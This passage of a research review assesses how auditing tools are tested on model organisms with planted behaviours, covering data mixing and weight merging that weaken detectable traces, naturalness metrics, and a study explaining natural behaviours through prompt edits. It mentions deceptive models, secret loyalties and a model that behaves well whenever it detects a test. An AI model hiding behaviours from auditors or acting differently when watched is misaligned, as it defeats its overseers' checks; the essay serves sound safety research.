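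### Does unrelated data remove the traces?

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data into the fine-tuning as possible. If only half of the documents concern baking, a model biased towards baking in every context will do worse on the other half, so training no longer favours that bias. They kept 40,000 documents about false facts and added web text. Even one page of web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5.

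Szablewski and colleagues also used equal amounts, but found no such rule. In eight comparisons on OLMo with activation oracles, mixing made the behaviour clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. Results for distilled models were just as inconsistent. Mixing lowered the oracles' accuracy by an average of 17.4 points for students of conversation-trained teachers, but raised it by 9.8 points for students of document-trained ones.

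Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed, whereas Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the behaviour equally strong. With the number of documents fixed, mixing also weakened the planted beliefs, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B, where the traces disappeared fastest. Some of the fading may therefore have occurred because the models had learned less. That can't be the whole explanation, because the traces also faded in the other two models, whose beliefs weakened much less.

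The tools also differ, since Minder and colleagues didn't use activation oracles, which produced the clearest contradiction. Both teams used the logit lens. In Szablewski and colleagues' study, it found somewhat less in the mixed models, though many of its readings were too weak to count. I think that mixing does remove the constant shift towards one subject, and that activation oracles can pick up other signs of the behaviour.

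 Running both sets of tools on the same models, with the behaviour held at several matched strengths, would test this.

### Measuring how natural a model is

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose that anyone who plants a behaviour should also measure what else the training changed. They check how often the behaviour appears with and without its trigger, then compare the model with its original version on general knowledge, conversation quality and two measures of naturalness.

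For the first of these measures, both versions solve the same school mathematics problems. A language model that has seen a few labelled examples then guesses which version wrote each solution. If it is right a share *d* of the time, the score is

2(1 − *d*), up to a maximum of 1

so a judge who can only guess gives a score of 1, and one who is right 75 percent of the time gives 0.5. The measure of activation naturalness applies Patchscope to average activation differences, as Minder and colleagues did. Its score is 1 minus the share of the resulting words that relate to the planted behaviour. Both go further than the histograms of weights that made InterpBench's networks look natural, because they examine what the models write and compute.

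Wang and colleagues measured 80 of Pando's models and found an average reasoning score of 0.467, which means the judge could tell them from the original about 77 percent of the time. Retraining them with DPO to follow the same decision rules made their reasoning much more natural.

Unnatural training doesn't always make a behaviour easier to find. Among 19 of the OLMo models from Szablewski and colleagues' study, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Damage from the training may have garbled the signal. But the 19 models cover only three behaviours, so differences between the behaviours could explain some of the correlation.

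Wang and colleagues also built their own models, which give biased answers to medical questions. One diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, another recommends aggressive treatment for young patients, and another prefers low doses for Asian patients. Mixing in chat data made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models copied the style of the added data. One dataset raised the share of solutions written as bullet lists from 1.5 to 11.1 percent. These models had almost no readable traces in their activations before mixing, so there was little for it to remove.

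Their preferred remedy is merging, which averages the weights of the original and trained models:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*(original) + *q* *W*(trained)

In the example they trace in detail, the bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as at 1, and became too weak only at 0.6 and below. Merged models had the best combined scores for all three biases. But merging may do little to remove the traces that Minder and colleagues found. If fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, multiplying that change by 0.8 roughly multiplies the activation difference by 0.8 and keeps its direction the same. Their method searches for the best multiple of that difference anyway.

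When an AI agent audited 163 of the medical models, naturalness was related to how much the tools revealed, but not in a consistent direction. The Jacobian lens revealed less about gender-biased models with better conversation (a correlation of −0.40) but more about race-biased models with better medical accuracy (+0.49). A tester therefore couldn't tell from a good score alone whether a model would be an easy or hard case.

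The standard itself is also a problem, because the original model gets a perfect score on every measure of naturalness without having the behaviour. These scores measure how little the planting changed the model, whereas a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might differ from its earlier self in many ways. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are only proxies for realism and that people could optimise for them at the expense of realism.

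### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Another approach uses behaviours that models already have. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, look for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and establish its causes by experiment. Their program collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a language model picks out odd behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses to each version, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

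In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

With inputs of 10 and 2, the code returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, typically 2 to 9. The names `max` and `min` caused the error, which appeared in 1 of 30 responses after the agent renamed them to `a` and `b`.

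The experiments provide known answers without anyone having to plant a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. They discard the cases in between. This is sensible because, with 30 responses per version, the difference between two frequencies can have a standard error of 13 points.

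Claude Opus 4.8 was given these claims, together with the conversation, and estimated how likely each was to be true. In some runs, it could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder (a model trained to describe activations in words). All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved its predictions here for either of the two models studied. Neither replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro nor a night of automated attempts to find better prompts and settings changed this result.

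Karvonen and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that, in a model trained to hide a secret word, an investigator can look for an active concept that does not appear in the conversation, whereas the cause of the `randomNum` error is visible in the prompt. The tools usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder stated such a connection for only 0.6 percent of the true claims.

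This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed both the task and the kind of model. In auditing games, the investigator has to discover an unknown behaviour planted in a model, whereas the task here was to find the cause of a known behaviour in an ordinary model. The tools might fail at this second task on models with planted behaviours too. Testers could find out by giving Opus similar claims about a fine-tuned model, such as the claim that it would still mention submarines if the user asked about fishing boats.

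The test has other limits. Anyone who can edit the prompt can get the answer by experiment, without a tool, so success would matter mainly as evidence that the tool can be trusted where no such experiment is possible. The tools could only read activations, because changing activations would come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows how many of the claims can be predicted at all, so the result doesn't show how far the tools fell short of what was achievable.

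### A mismatch that nobody can measure

Testing a tool on planted behaviours that differ from natural ones is like checking a program with a misspecified simulator. The tool can recover every planted behaviour and still fail on a real model. Similarly, a program that passed simulation-based calibration gave intervals that were too narrow when the real measurements were noisier than the simulated ones. Szablewski and colleagues' study is like building a suspected mismatch into the check, and it shows how much a tool's score depends on the training recipe, at least among the recipes tested.

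The comparison fails at the next step. A statistician who suspects that the simulator has too little noise can look at real measurements, and sometimes repeat them to estimate the noise. To do the same, testers would need a representative sample of hidden behaviours that arose naturally, with the right answer for each. Arcadia Alignment describes a model organism as a sample from the class of all models with some property, such as a secret loyalty. But the people who build the organisms choose the sample, and many members of the class may not exist yet.

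Testing on natural cases that have already been discovered wouldn't solve this, because those tend to be the ones that existing methods can find. Suppose there are 100 hidden behaviours and auditors have found 20 of them. A new tool that works much like the old ones might detect 18 of those 20 (90 percent) but only 4 of the other 80 (5 percent). A test on the known cases would therefore greatly overestimate how well the tool finds behaviours that are still hidden.

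Karvonen and colleagues' method avoids planting, but it has a similar bias. It can study only behaviours that show up in a model's responses and that editing the prompt can switch on or off. A model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test would give the method no examples of how it behaves otherwise.
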